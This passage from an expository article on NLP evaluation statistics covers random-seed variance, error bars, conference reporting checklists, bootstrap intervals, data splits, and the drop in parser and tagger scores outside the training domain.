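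| Use of seeds | Bethard's verdict | Articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Try several seeds and keep the model that does best on development data | Safe | 12 |
| Train several models with different seeds and let them vote | Safe | 13 |
| Measure how sensitive one system is to the seed | Safe | 12 |
| Use a single fixed seed | Risky | 24 |
| Compare systems on scores that differ only in the seed | Risky | 24 |

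His verdicts follow from treating the seed as one more setting to tune. On that view, trying several seeds and keeping the best is ordinary tuning, and fixing one seed is like never tuning the learning rate. A score from one fixed seed therefore underestimates the architecture's best performance, though not necessarily its average performance. A fixed seed also doesn't guarantee identical reruns.

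Bethard's other risky category is comparing architectures by changing only the seed, and he quotes Reimers and Gurevych's reruns of the two name taggers as an example. He argues that such comparisons answer neither of the questions researchers usually have. If the question is which architecture can produce the best model, changing only the seed generates "a bunch of suboptimal models". He recommends tuning the seed along with everything else, then testing the two winners against each other on resampled versions of the test set. If the question is which architecture is better in general, the comparison should cover all the settings each architecture could have, and seed-only runs are "a small biased slice of the family".

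Reimers and Gurevych ran an experiment of this broader kind in the same paper. For name tagging, they drew 232 configurations at random and trained each with both of the final layers compared earlier. The layer that scores the whole sequence of tags together did better in 90.5% of the configurations, with a median difference of 0.66 points. This supports a claim about the design across configurations, which reruns of a single configuration could not do.

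But seed-only runs do show whether one published recipe, with its published settings, would beat another if someone trained both again. Ma and Hovy's claim to have beaten Lample's system compared two such recipes, so the reruns were the right test of it. Sälevä and colleagues note that the field has not settled the matter. They contrast Bethard's warning with the recommendation of Ulmer and colleagues (2022) to judge significance from several training runs.

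Bethard calls his count illustrative. He took only the first 100 search results and classified every article himself. He thinks the count understates the problem, since a paper that never mentions a random seed probably used a single fixed one.

Newer counts cover different sets of papers, so they don't show a trend. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 papers from 2018 to 2024 that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most such papers test existing models rather than train new ones, so seeds are only part of what is missing. The 2025 retrieval study *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* found that none of the papers it built on had reported the effect of changing the seed. It also suggests, without establishing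 it, that some researchers probably try seeds until the results look good. The calculations above show how well that would work.

### What conferences ask for

Since the early 2020s the large conferences have required authors to fill in a checklist. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, had a single line on this in 2021, which asked whether authors reported error bars, for example over random seeds. The guidelines for 2026 are much more detailed. NeurIPS asks authors to state:

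- which factors the error bars capture, such as initialisation or the split between training and test data
- how they calculated the bars, and under what assumptions
- whether the bars show the standard deviation or the standard error.

NeurIPS lets authors report error bars of one standard deviation or standard error if they say so, but it prefers two. It also warns against symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values, such as the 114 above.

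ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing system that NLP conferences share, has a checklist question on the same subject, C3. It asks for descriptive statistics such as error bars, and whether each result is a single run, a mean or a maximum, so an accurate answer would reveal a best-of-20 score. C3 does not mention standard deviation or standard error by name, and it accepts error bars from either runs with different seeds or a Clopper–Pearson interval. That interval is a confidence interval for a percentage and reflects the limited number of test items but not the seed, so two papers can both answer "Yes" to C3 with error bars that measure different things.

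Both checklists allow "No" with a reason, and one acceptable reason NeurIPS gives is that error bars would take too much computation. It is hard to tell how much the checklists have changed reporting. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, compared 10,405 responses from four conferences in 2020 and 2021 with 50 papers from 2018 that researchers had checked by hand. Reporting of summary statistics such as means, variances and error bars appeared to have gone up, but the later figures are self-reported, and Magnusson and colleagues warn that they are probably too high. Acceptance rates rose with the number of "Yes" answers, but submissions that answered "Yes" to everything were accepted less often than that trend predicted, probably because some authors had ticked every box without checking.

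Since 2025, answers to the Responsible NLP Checklist have been public, at least for accepted papers. ACL Rolling Review announced the change in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), hoping authors would take more care. For *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) collected 73,922 answers from 3,214 EMNLP 2025 papers. Across all questions, they judged 44.9% of the justifications for "No" to be poor, meaning brief or empty, and 6% of the checklists contained contradictions.

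Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, doubts that the rules are worth having. He finds the 2021 question reasonable, since it is good to know whether a result is stable, but sees no evidence that the later detail has improved any papers. He points out that the field's big advances came without careful statistics, and that on a test of 15 hard problems it is more informative to look at the answers. He has a point about striking results, such as a machine solving a problem no machine had solved before, but a claim that one parser is 0.07 points better than another needs an error bar.

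### The cost of more runs

The usual reason for reporting a single run is that training costs too much, which is true for the largest models. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) answers "No" to the NeurIPS question because repeating full pretraining runs is often too expensive. Instead, it checks whether the same trends appear across model sizes, numbers of machines and communication settings. This is a sensible substitute, because a method that wins in every one of many settings is unlikely to have won through lucky seeds, even with only one run per setting. However, it doesn't measure the spread in any one setting, so it can't support a claim that rests on a small gap in one of them.

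The argument that repeated runs take too much compute is much weaker for parsers and taggers. Reimers and Gurevych trained 50,000 networks for their study, after making their code about six times as fast per pass over the data as Ma and Hovy's, but few groups need that many runs. Most projects already train many versions of a system while choosing its settings, so the final runs are a small part of the total compute. A team that has tried 50 configurations would add only 8% to its training compute by running the final one four more times, or 16% if it did the same for a competing system of similar size.

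The compute needed for extra runs doesn't explain every missing standard deviation, either. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) includes averages over three seeds and the best result for each method, but no error bars. The runs were already done, and the three scores would have fitted in an appendix.

Whether a few runs are enough depends on the size of the effect. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) audits agents that learn by trial and error in a simulated grid world. Its pilot used three seeds, which could support only a claim of a gap of about 20 percentage points or more. The agent with a memory turned out to lead the one without by 25 points and was ahead on 29 of 30 seeds. Three runs can be a reasonable start for effects that large, but the gaps on the WSJ benchmark are often a tenth of a point, and a later section calculates how many runs those need.

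When a team can't do even a second run, Bethard accepts a single seed, provided that the team openly acknowledges the risk. When a team can do only a few runs, he suggests drawing a fixed number of random combinations of settings, with the seed as one of the settings. With ten runs, for example, each run tests a new seed and a new configuration at once. But the ten scores mix the two effects, so readers can't tell how much of the spread comes from the seed alone.

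## Variation from test sentences and data splits

A "±" over several seeds and a "±" from resampling the test set measure different kinds of variation, and neither includes variation from how the data is split into training and test sentences.

| Source of variation | What changes | What stays the same | Needs retraining? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seed | Starting weights, order of examples, dropout | All the data | Yes |
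| Test sentences | Which sentences make up the test | The trained model | No |
| Data split | Which sentences are for training and which for testing | The learning approach | Yes |

### A finite sample of test sentences

Another sample of *Wall Street Journal* sentences would be slightly easier or harder than the usual test section, and the same trained tagger would get a slightly different score on it. For accuracy, the binomial formula estimates the size of this test-sampling error:

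standard error = √( p × (1 − p) / n )

Here p is the accuracy and n is the number of test items. The formula treats each word as a coin flip that comes up "correct" with probability p.

Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, retrained TnT, a tagger from 2000, and it tagged 96.46% of 129,654 test words correctly. The standard error of this accuracy is √(0.9646 × 0.0354 / 129,654) = 0.0005, or 0.05 percentage points. The 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, is 96.36% to 96.56%, the same as the one Gorman and Bedrick report.

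Few test sets are that large. The RTE validation set has 277 examples, so an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of 2.8 points and a 95% interval more than ten points wide. On CoNLL 2003, a tagger that finds 91% of the 5,648 names has a standard error of about 0.38 points in recall. That is larger than the standard deviation across seeds for either name tagger in the 2016 dispute (0.24 and 0.18 points).

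The coin-flip model assumes that errors are independent, and in tagging they often aren't. One of Gorman and Bedrick's test sentences is the headline "Chicken Chains Ruffled By Loss of Customers". Several taggers rely on capital letters to spot proper nouns, and one of them, LAPOS, got five of the seven tags wrong. When errors cluster like this, the test set is effectively smaller, and the true standard error is larger than the formula gives.

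### The bootstrap over sentences

For F1, the usual method is the bootstrap, which simulates new test sets by redrawing sentences from the existing one. Berg-Kirkpatrick, Burkett and Klein (2012), in *An Empirical Investigation of Statistical Significance in NLP*, used it with several metrics, including F1 for constituency parsing. For a name tagger on CoNLL 2003, it works like this:

1. Run the trained tagger once on all 3,684 test sentences. For each sentence, record the number of names it predicted, the number in the reference and the number it got right.
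2. Draw 3,684 sentences at random from the test set, putting each one back after drawing it. Some sentences come up two or three times, and about 37% don't come up at all.
3. Add up the recorded counts over the drawn sentences and compute a single F1 from the totals.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 1,000 times.
5. Take the standard deviation of the resulting F1 scores as the standard error, and their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as a 95% interval.

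The binomial formula doesn't fit F1, because F1 is not a share of a fixed number of items. It can also be written as

F1 = 2 × correct / (predicted + reference)

For the wrong parse of "She saw it", this gives 2 × 2 / (3 + 4) = 4/7, as before. The number of names a tagger predicts depends on the sentences in the sample, so both the numerator and the denominator vary between samples.

A test set's F1 is computed from counts pooled across all sentences, not by averaging the sentences' F1 scores. Suppose a tagger predicts ten names in a sentence that has ten and gets nine right, then predicts one name in a sentence that has one and gets it wrong. The two sentences have F1 scores of 0.90 and 0, which average 0.45, but the pooled F1 is 18/22, or 0.82. The bootstrap accounts for this by recomputing the pooled F1 on each resampled test set.

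Gorman and Bedrick point out that F1 also has a known statistical distribution, so a formula is possible. The bootstrap has the further advantage of resampling whole sentences, so errors that cluster within a sentence widen the interval as they should. It still misses clustering across sentences. A tagger that mislabels a company's name will probably mislabel it throughout an article, and accounting for that would require resampling whole articles.

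Dependency parsing can need the bootstrap as well. In the 2018 CoNLL contest, parsers started from raw text and had to find the word boundaries themselves, so their output could have more or fewer words than the reference. As Zeman, Hajič and colleagues (2018), in *CoNLL 2018 Shared Task*, explain, the organisers therefore defined the labelled attachment score as an F1. They computed it on each of 82 test sets and ranked systems by the average. These are four neighbouring entries in Universal Dependencies' *LAS Ranking*:

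| Rank | System | Average LAS | p-value against the next system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | TurkuNLP | 73.28 ± 0.14 | 0.039 |
| 3–5 | UDPipe Future | 73.11 ± 0.13 | 0.221 |
| 3–5 | LATTICE | 73.02 ± 0.14 | 0.461 |
| 3–5 | ICS PAS | 73.02 ± 0.14 | below 0.001 |

The intervals for TurkuNLP and UDPipe Future overlap, but the difference between the systems is significant. This is possible because the p-values come from a paired bootstrap, which scores both systems on the same resampled sentences and computes the difference between their scores. A sample with many hard sentences lowers both scores, so the difference varies less than it would if each system had its own sample.

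The "±" here is a 95% interval from resampling the output of one submission per team. It contains no variation from seeds.

### Ninety treebanks with new seeds and new splits

UDPipe's developers fixed the parser's random seed to make training repeatable, so it is a good test of the variation that a fixed seed hides. Çöltekin (2020, *Verification, Reproduction and Replication of NLP Experiments*) retrained version 1.2 on 90 treebanks from Universal Dependencies, a multilingual collection with a shared annotation scheme. With the original seed, the scores matched the published ones exactly.

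Çöltekin then trained ten times on each treebank, setting the random seed from the computer's clock. In a further experiment, Çöltekin pooled each treebank's sentences and randomly split them ten times into training, development and test sets of the original sizes. The work took more than ten months of processor time, even without the five largest treebanks.

| | Ten seeds, standard split | Ten random splits |
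| --- | --- | --- |
| Average range of LAS (highest minus lowest) | 1.30 | 2.25 |
| Smallest and largest range | 0.40 to 7.89 | 0.65 to 9.68 |
| Treebanks with the published score outside the range | 21 of 90 | 57 of 90 |

Çöltekin gives ranges to criticize the habit of publishing a single score, and agrees that a study reporting a mean should also give a standard deviation. If scores are normally distributed, ten runs span about 3.1 standard deviations on average, so a range of 1.30 points corresponds to a standard deviation across seeds of roughly 0.4 points.

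If the published run were an ordinary draw, it would be the highest or lowest of the eleven runs 2 times in 11, or on about 16 of the 90 treebanks. The 21 published scores outside the seed range are within chance variation of that number. So the published scores were not unusually lucky or unlucky, but each could have fallen anywhere in a range averaging more than a point.

Chance would again put only about 16 scores outside the random-split range, so the 57 found there need a different explanation. In 53 of them, every random split gave a higher score than the published split. Published and random-split scores differed by 2.72 points on average, and by 12.30 points on one treebank. Çöltekin's explanation is that the test sentences in most treebanks were not chosen at random, so the standard test set is less like the training data than a random one would be.

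Çöltekin also notes that the systems just above and below UDPipe in the 2018 contest were less than 0.20 points away, and concludes that the choice of seed could have decided the ranking. Two facts weaken this conclusion. The gaps match those around UDPipe Future, whereas Çöltekin retrained version 1.2, a different system. They are also gaps between averages over 82 test sets, and averaging cancels much of the seed noise. If the spread were 0.4 points on each treebank, the spread of the average would be only about 0.05 points, or somewhat more if a few treebanks are very noisy. A different seed could plausibly reverse the 0.09-point gap below UDPipe Future, but probably not the 0.17-point gap above it.

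The point holds on a single treebank, where most parsing papers make their claims. On all 90 treebanks, the best and worst of the ten seeds differed significantly in a bootstrap test (p < 0.05), as did the best and worst runs of Ma and Hovy's tagger.

Çöltekin partly blames reviewing rules for unreported variation. The SemEval 2020 contest asked reviewers to give 5 points for results they could easily reproduce, but only 4 if the results might vary somewhat because of sample variance. An author who fixed the seed and hid the variation could therefore get a better mark than one who reported it.

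### Taggers ranked on random splits

Gorman and Bedrick tested whether a ranking of systems stays the same when the data split changes. They chose nine part-of-speech taggers published between 2000 and 2018, each with a reported state-of-the-art score on the standard WSJ split. Three would not compile or run properly. The other six ranked in the published order, and on the Penn Treebank every difference between them was significant under McNemar's test. This test uses only the words that exactly one of two taggers gets right. If the taggers are equally good, each should get about half of those words right.

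They then randomly split the sentences twenty times into 80% training, 10% development and 10% test data, and retrained all six taggers on each split. They did the same with OntoNotes, in which a single experienced annotator had retagged much of the same WSJ text. The table shows how often the higher-ranked tagger was significantly better, after a correction for running twenty tests.

| Comparison | Accuracy on the standard split | Penn Treebank, of 20 splits | OntoNotes, of 20 splits |
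| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collins over TnT | 97.14 and 96.46 | 20 | 20 |
| LAPOS over Collins | 97.22 and 97.14 | 20 | 7 |
| Stanford over LAPOS | 97.35 and 97.22 | 1 | 0 |
| NLP4J over Stanford | 97.42 and 97.35 | 19 | 20 |
| Flair over NLP4J | 97.74 and 97.42 | 20 | 20 |

Most of the ranking on the standard split held up across twenty random splits of the same corpus. The exception was the Stanford tagger's lead over LAPOS, which was significant on the standard split but on only one of the random splits. The size of a lead on the standard split did not reliably predict whether it would last. NLP4J's lead over Stanford held up even though it was only 0.07 points, compared with Stanford's 0.13-point lead over LAPOS.

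The correction makes each test strict, so a nonsignificant difference doesn't mean the taggers' ranking reversed. On the Penn Treebank, the Stanford tagger scored below LAPOS in only two of the twenty splits, which suggests its advantage there is real but tiny. On OntoNotes, it scored below LAPOS in fourteen. Gorman and Bedrick conclude that a significant win on the standard split can be "overfit to the standard split", and they recommend also testing on random splits before claiming a new state of the art.

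Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) replied in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, arguing that standard and random splits both make systems look better than they are, because the test sentences come from the same collection as the training sentences. A neural tagger they tested removed 0.961 of a random guesser's errors on the standard split and 0.962 on random splits, but 0.927 on articles from the Xinhua news agency. They call the Xinhua text in-domain because it is also news, but it comes from a different source, so it is out-of-domain in the usual sense.

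The choice of test data also changed which tagger scored higher. Removing the tagger's final layer, which scores the whole sequence of tags together, lowered the score from 0.962 to 0.952 on random splits. On Xinhua it raised the score from 0.927 to 0.930, and that difference was significant. Søgaard and colleagues accept that annotators may have labelled the two sources differently, which could explain the tagging result, but they found similar drops on tasks with no human annotators. For example, a classifier that uses BERT to detect swapped words scored 0.808 on random splits and 0.450 on a new sample of books.

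They prefer using several independently collected test sets. If those aren't available, they recommend deliberately hard splits, such as testing on sentences longer than any in the training data. Across their seven tasks, splits built to make training and test data as different as possible gave the closest estimates of scores on new text, though the estimates were still too optimistic on four tasks.

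The main reason to keep a standard split is that a team can compare its score with every published one without retraining other systems. Retraining one of the six taggers, Flair, on twenty random splits took substantial computing resources. Random splits can also make the test easier by scattering sentences from one article across training and test data. In the standard WSJ split, the word "asbestos" occurs fifteen times in a single training document and once in the test set. A random split would tend to put some of those fifteen sentences in the test set, where a tagger trained on the rest would find them easy. It therefore seems better to use random splits alongside the standard one, as Gorman and Bedrick advise, than to replace it.

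### Which source is largest

A random split changes the training and test sentences together, and often the seed as well. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) isolated each source of variation by training 200 times with everything else fixed. They used five tasks: RTE and SST with BERT, two image tasks, and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule.

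To vary the data, they drew a training set with replacement from the whole dataset and tested on examples left out of the draw. This is also a bootstrap, but it takes much more compute than redrawing test sentences because each draw requires training a new model.

Redrawing the data caused the most variation. Changing the starting weights generally caused less than half as much variance, about the same as changing the order of the training examples. The difference is smaller in standard deviations, because halving the variance only reduces the standard deviation to about 71% of its original value. Repeating the search for the best settings, such as the learning rate, caused about as much variance as changing the starting weights, but researchers almost never repeat that search. Here too, the separate variances do not add up to the total.

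On the three classification tasks, the binomial formula gave a spread in scores close to what Bouthillier and colleagues measured when they redrew the data. They infer that most of this spread comes from the limited size of the test set. If so, a larger test set would reduce the biggest source of variation without any change to training.

More seeds would not. Bouthillier and colleagues give the variance of a mean over k runs that share something fixed, such as the settings:

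variance of the mean = V / k + ((k − 1) / k) × ρ × V

V is the variance of a single run's score, and ρ is the average correlation between runs, which comes from whatever they share. If ρ is 0, the variance of the mean of k runs is V/k, as in the usual standard error. If ρ is 0.5, averaging five runs reduces the variance to 0.6 V, and averaging a hundred reduces it only to about 0.5 V.

In experiments by Bouthillier and colleagues, varying only the starting weights did little to make results more reliable, however many runs they added. On RTE, where it helped most, the result was only as reliable as two ideal runs, which redo everything, including the search for settings. Varying everything except that search was as reliable as 2 to 100 ideal runs, depending on the task. A hundred runs that didn't repeat the search took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours for a hundred ideal runs. The researchers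 therefore recommend randomising as much as possible in each run, and propose a rule for deciding when one system beats another.

### Whether a lucky seed stays lucky

If one seed scores higher than another, its model may be better in general, or it may only suit those particular test items. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, separated these two explanations using image classifiers, which need little enough compute to train in huge numbers. Jordan trained 60,000 copies of a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, changing only the seed. Accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best seeds scored above 95%.

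Jordan then split the 10,000 test images into two halves and found that networks that did well on one half did barely better than average on the other. The top quarter on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points, and the best network on the first half scored below average on the second.

The networks make nearly independent errors on different images. Each image has its own probability of being misclassified, and whether a run gets one image right is almost unrelated to whether it gets another right. For example, 36.2% of networks classified one image correctly and 60.7% another. If the two were independent, 21.97% would get both right, and the actual figure was 21.83%. Independent errors across the whole test set would give a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan measured 0.149. From the small excess, Jordan estimated that accuracy on an unlimited supply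 of similar images would have a standard deviation of 0.033 points between runs. The seed spread on the test set was therefore mostly noise from having only 10,000 images, and the networks were almost equally good.

This depends on training long enough. Networks trained for only four passes through the training images had a standard deviation of 0.56 points, and 0.52 points of that reflected real differences in quality.

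Jordan also fine-tuned BERT-base and BERT-large 1,000 times each on the paraphrase task MRPC. BERT-base behaved like the image classifiers. The top 15% of its seeds on validation data were only 0.09 points better than average on the test data. Its scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, with an estimated 0.21 points of real variation. For BERT-large, which Dodge and colleagues used, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its variation was real. Picking the best of many runs makes sense for BERT-large, but for BERT-base it mostly overfits the validation set.

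Jordan did not test taggers or parsers. The weak correlation between development and test scores for Lample's name tagger (0.229 over 41 runs) looks more like the result for BERT-base than for BERT-large, but the development and test data come from different months, so the comparison isn't clean. Jordan's finding also applies only to new data from the same source. The real differences between runs were much larger on image sets that differed from the training images. Jordan estimated their standard deviation at 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, against 0.034 on the standard ImageNet validation set.

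### Bootstrap intervals and training seeds in one paper

de la Selle (2026), in *From Transcription to Semantic Corpus Analysis*, reports both kinds of error bar for the same systems. The systems turn Latin sentences into vectors of numbers in order to find where early Christian writers quoted or alluded to the Bible. The test text is Augustine's *De Trinitate*, with 4,410 sentences, of which 1,189 contain a biblical reference that experts have verified. de la Selle adapted a Latin language model in two ways. TSDAE trains it to reconstruct damaged sentences, and CSE trains it to give matching vectors to two slightly different encodings of the same sentence.

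CSE ranked a correct verse first for 61% of the 1,189 sentences, compared with 48% for the next best system. The 95% bootstrap intervals, from 1,000 resamples of the sentences, were 58% to 63% and 46% to 51%. The choice of test sentences is therefore very unlikely to explain the lead, but the intervals cover only one trained copy of each system. To measure variation between training runs, de la Selle trained CSE with three seeds and got a standard deviation of 2.9 points. The 13-point lead is more than four times that, so a lucky seed is also unlikely to explain it.

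de la Selle describes the seed variation as being of the same order as the sampling variation, but the comparison sets a standard deviation against half the width of a 95% interval, which is 1.96 standard errors. The standard error from sampling is about 1.4 points, which the binomial formula also gives, so the seed standard deviation is about twice as large, though three seeds are too few to pin it down.

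The two error bars are less conclusive about which system is better at the other task, deciding whether a sentence contains a biblical reference. On AUC, the probability that a sentence with a reference scores higher than one without, TSDAE got 0.90 and CSE got 0.87. The bootstrap intervals do not overlap, and the gap is a little over twice CSE's seed standard deviation of 0.013. But TSDAE took too many resources to train more than once, so its seed spread is unknown. On average precision, TSDAE got 0.81 and CSE got 0.79. The intervals overlap and the gap is about equal to CSE's seed standard deviation, so neither error bar is evidence that TSDAE is better on this measure.

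## Parser and tagger scores outside the training domain

Nearly all the parser and tagger spreads so far were measured on text similar to the training text. On other text, average scores usually drop by anywhere from two or three points to more than twenty. The spread between runs also seems to grow, but few papers report the figures needed to confirm this.

### How far constituency parsers fall

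Fried and colleagues averaged the scores of each neural parser they trained on the WSJ over five runs with different starting weights. The table shows the F1 of their Chart parser, a typical span-scoring parser, with and without BERT.

| Test text | Chart | Increase in error | Chart with BERT | Increase in error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WSJ test section | 93.27 | | 95.64 | |
| Brown (general prose) | 88.04 | 78% | 93.10 | 58% |
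| English Web Treebank | 82.22 | 164% | 88.72 | 159% |
| Genia (biomedical) | 82.68 | 157% | 87.54 | 186% |

The error is 100 minus F1, and the increase is relative to the error on the WSJ:

increase in error = (error on new text − error on WSJ) / error on WSJ

With BERT, the parser's error rises from 4.36 points on the WSJ to 6.90 on Brown, an increase of 2.54 / 4.36, or 58%. Fried and colleagues give these percentage increases for the parser without BERT, and the last column applies the same formula to their BERT scores. On biomedical text, the parser with BERT has nearly three times its WSJ error.

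A parser can look worse when judged by its relative increase in error just because it is better on the WSJ. The Berkeley parser, an older system without a neural network, scored 90.06 on the WSJ and 79.11 on Genia, a 110% increase in error. The Chart parser without BERT has a larger increase (157%) but scored 3.57 points higher on Genia, so it is the better choice for parsing biomedical abstracts.

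Fried and colleagues compared four parsers without pretraining, two neural and two not, and found that a higher WSJ score went with higher scores on all the other corpora. This suggests that years of work on the WSJ had not produced parsers that suited only that newspaper. The gains were smaller on the other corpora, though. Compared with the non-neural Berkeley parser, the neural Chart parser removes 32% of the error on the WSJ but only 17% to 22% on the other three corpora. Neural networks don't seem to be the reason for the smaller gains. BLLIP, the other non-neural parser, and In-Order, a neural one that builds the tree step by step, scored 91.48 and 91.47 on the WSJ, and neither was consistently ahead elsewhere.

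Fried and colleagues found that adding BERT to the Chart parser did not consistently help more outside the WSJ than on it. BERT removed 35% of the error on the WSJ, 42% on Brown, 37% on web text and 28% on Genia. They had expected larger gains outside the WSJ because BERT was pretrained on a lot of text that isn't newswire. They suggest that the benefit may depend on how close the new text is to the books and Wikipedia articles in the pretraining data. On Chinese, BERT removed half of the In-Order parser's error in domain but only a quarter on broadcast conversations, where F1 was still 75.88.

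F1 also understates the out-of-domain drop for users who need fully correct trees. With BERT, the In-Order parser got every bracket right in 57% of WSJ sentences but in only 18% of Genia sentences.

### Where in-domain gains grow, and where they reverse

Later work has tested parsers on the Multi-domain Constituency Treebank (MCTB), which has 1,000 sentences each of dialogue, forum posts, law, literature and product reviews. Cui, Yang and Zhang (2021), in *Investigating Non-local Features for Neural Constituency Parsing*, trained a parser to predict the usual labels and also which phrases occur together under one parent. This raised F1 by 0.20 points on the WSJ, to 95.92, and by an average of 2.97 points, to 89.85, across the five MCTB domains and a biomedical set. F1 rose by 4.65 points on literature and fell by 0.18 on biomedical text.

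Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Rule-Based Decoding*, found a similar pattern when they forbade label combinations that never occur in the training trees. Their parser gained 0.21 points on the WSJ and 1.41 on MCTB. Fried and colleagues' In-Order parser with BERT, which uses the structure it has already built, outscored the Chart parser by 0.07 points on the WSJ and 0.55 on web text, though a later section covers whether such gaps exceed the noise. All three improvements were very small on the WSJ and larger elsewhere, which suggests that knowledge of how the parts of a tree fit together matters more on unfamiliar text.

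Parser rankings can also reverse outside the training domain. *Better Smatch = Better Parser?* (2022) compares parsers for Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), which represents a sentence's meaning as a graph. It reports that a parser built on the pretrained model BART led one built on T5 by 2 points on the standard benchmark, measured by Smatch, an F1 score over the parts of the graph. On *The Little Prince*, human judges accepted 69% of the T5 parser's graphs and 58% of the BART parser's. Because the two comparisons use different measures, the reversal may come from the change of metric as well as the change of text.

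Parsers that use large language models also score lower outside newswire. *Self-Correction Makes LLMs Better Parsers* (2025) tested models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the WSJ and on 200 sentences from each MCTB domain, and every parser did much worse on MCTB. These models are now several generations old, but the result is still informative because a language model that sees five WSJ trees in its prompt has had almost no chance to specialise in newswire trees. Some of the drop probably comes from the MCTB sentences being harder to parse, or from prompt examples that don't cover their constructions. *Contrastive Learning on LLM Back Generation Treebank for Cross-domain Constituency Parsing* (2025) reports that ChatGPT and Llama-3 mostly failed to produce trees or produced trees with errors.

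### Discourse parsers and the value of many genres

Liu and Zeldes trained discourse parsers on two English collections. The RST Discourse Treebank (RST-DT) contains *Wall Street Journal* articles from 1989, and the Georgetown University Multilayer corpus (GUM) covers twelve genres, including fiction, interviews, Reddit posts and how-to guides. The span score measures whether the parser groups the right units, and the nuclearity score also measures whether it marks the right unit as more central. The scores are averages over five runs of one parser.

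| Training data | Test data | Span | Nuclearity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RST-DT | RST-DT | 76.5 | 65.9 |
| RST-DT | GUM, news only | 71.0 | 57.5 |
| RST-DT | GUM, all genres | 65.3 | 49.5 |
| GUM | GUM, all genres | 69.9 | 57.0 |
| GUM | RST-DT | 72.7 | 57.4 |

The parser trained only on RST-DT's WSJ articles lost 11.2 points of span score on GUM, and 5.5 points on GUM's news articles alone. The parser trained on GUM's twelve genres scored higher on the WSJ than on its own test set, though still 3.8 points below the RST-DT parser's WSJ score. This suggests that WSJ articles are easy to parse and that a high score on them is weak evidence of accuracy on other text. A second parser, which splits the text from the top down instead of joining units from the bottom up, showed the same pattern.

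The parser trained on RST-DT found the most central unit in only one of GUM's 24 test documents, while the parser trained on GUM found it in nine. This failure is especially bad for anyone who wants to summarise documents.

Liu and Zeldes also left one GUM genre at a time out of training and tested on it. The span score changed by less than 2 points for seven of the eight genres they tried, rising slightly for news and Reddit, but it fell by 9.3 points for how-to guides. In how-to guides, the parser had trouble with words like "until", which introduces a condition in "Don't use a joke until you're completely comfortable with it" but usually introduces a time in most other genres. A training set with six genres also beat sets of the same size with three genres by about one point, averaged over the three scores.

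### Taggers, entities and unusual genres

Aoyama, Behzad and colleagues (2023) built a harsher test, *GENTLE*, by annotating eight genres unlike anything in GUM, including poetry, mathematical proofs, course syllabuses and threat letters. They trained standard tools on GUM and averaged their scores over three runs.

| Task and score | GUM test | GENTLE | Lowest genre | Highest genre |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
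| Part-of-speech accuracy | 97.46 | 88.34 | 75.22 (syllabuses) | 95.89 (esports commentary) |
| Dependency parsing, LAS | 87.21 | 72.38 | 59.94 (syllabuses) | 82.77 (threat letters) |
| Entity recognition, F1 | 76.88 | 72.71 | 63.88 (legal) | 82.67 (proofs) |
| Discourse parsing, span | 70.07 | 62.15 | 55.77 (esports commentary) | 72.72 (legal) |

The hardest genre for one task can be the easiest for another. Legal text gave the worst entity scores but the best discourse scores. Entity recognition was better on proofs than on GUM because proofs mention many variables, which are easy to spot. The tagger and dependency parser started from plain text, so their scores include errors in finding word boundaries, which were common in syllabuses.

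When a second person annotated about a tenth of GENTLE, the two annotators agreed on 84.66% of labelled attachments, and the parser scored 76.22 on the same passages. In "410 U.S. 113", the citation for *Roe v. Wade*, one annotator treated the case number as the head and the other chose the volume. A parser can't do much better than the annotators' consistency allows, so some of the 15-point drop in LAS comes from text that is hard to annotate consistently.

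Other tagging tasks show losses of similar size:

- A combinatory categorial grammar (CCG) supertagger gives each word a detailed category that encodes how the word combines with its neighbours. *Revisiting Supertagging for Faster HPSG Pasing* (2023) cites a system with 95.5% accuracy in domain, 92.4% on Wikipedia and 81% on biomedical text.
- Semantic role labelling marks who did what to whom. *A Span Selection Model for Semantic Role Labeling* (2018) reports an F1 of 87.6 on the WSJ and 78.7 on Brown. Combining several models added 0.9 points on both.
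- For names, *Generalisation in Named Entity Recognition* (2017) reports average F1 scores of 76.74 in domain and 56.10 out of domain on names that occur in the training data. On names that don't, the scores were 53.76 and 47.73. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar names in domain was therefore larger than the loss on unfamiliar names from changing domain.

A test set from a different source can be easier. In *Out-of-Domain Evaluation of Finnish Dependency Parsing* (2022), a parser scored about one point of LAS higher on a separate collection called PUD than on its own test set. The paper concludes that PUD is easier and shouldn't count as out-of-domain data. It does count under the definition used here, because its source is different, so readers can't tell from the label "out-of-domain" alone whether a score will rise or fall.

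### Which papers print a spread

Most of the work above repeated its training, yet the results almost always appear as bare averages.

| Work | Runs | Spread in domain | Spread out of domain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fried and colleagues | 5 | No | No |
| Liu and Zeldes | 3 or 5 | No | No |
| Aoyama and colleagues | 3 | No | No |
| Cui and colleagues | 5 | No, but a p-value | No |
| Shi and colleagues | 5 | Development set only | No |

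Shi and colleagues' development scores have standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.06 points over five runs. It isn't clear what varied between the runs, because the paper also gives a single fixed seed, 777.

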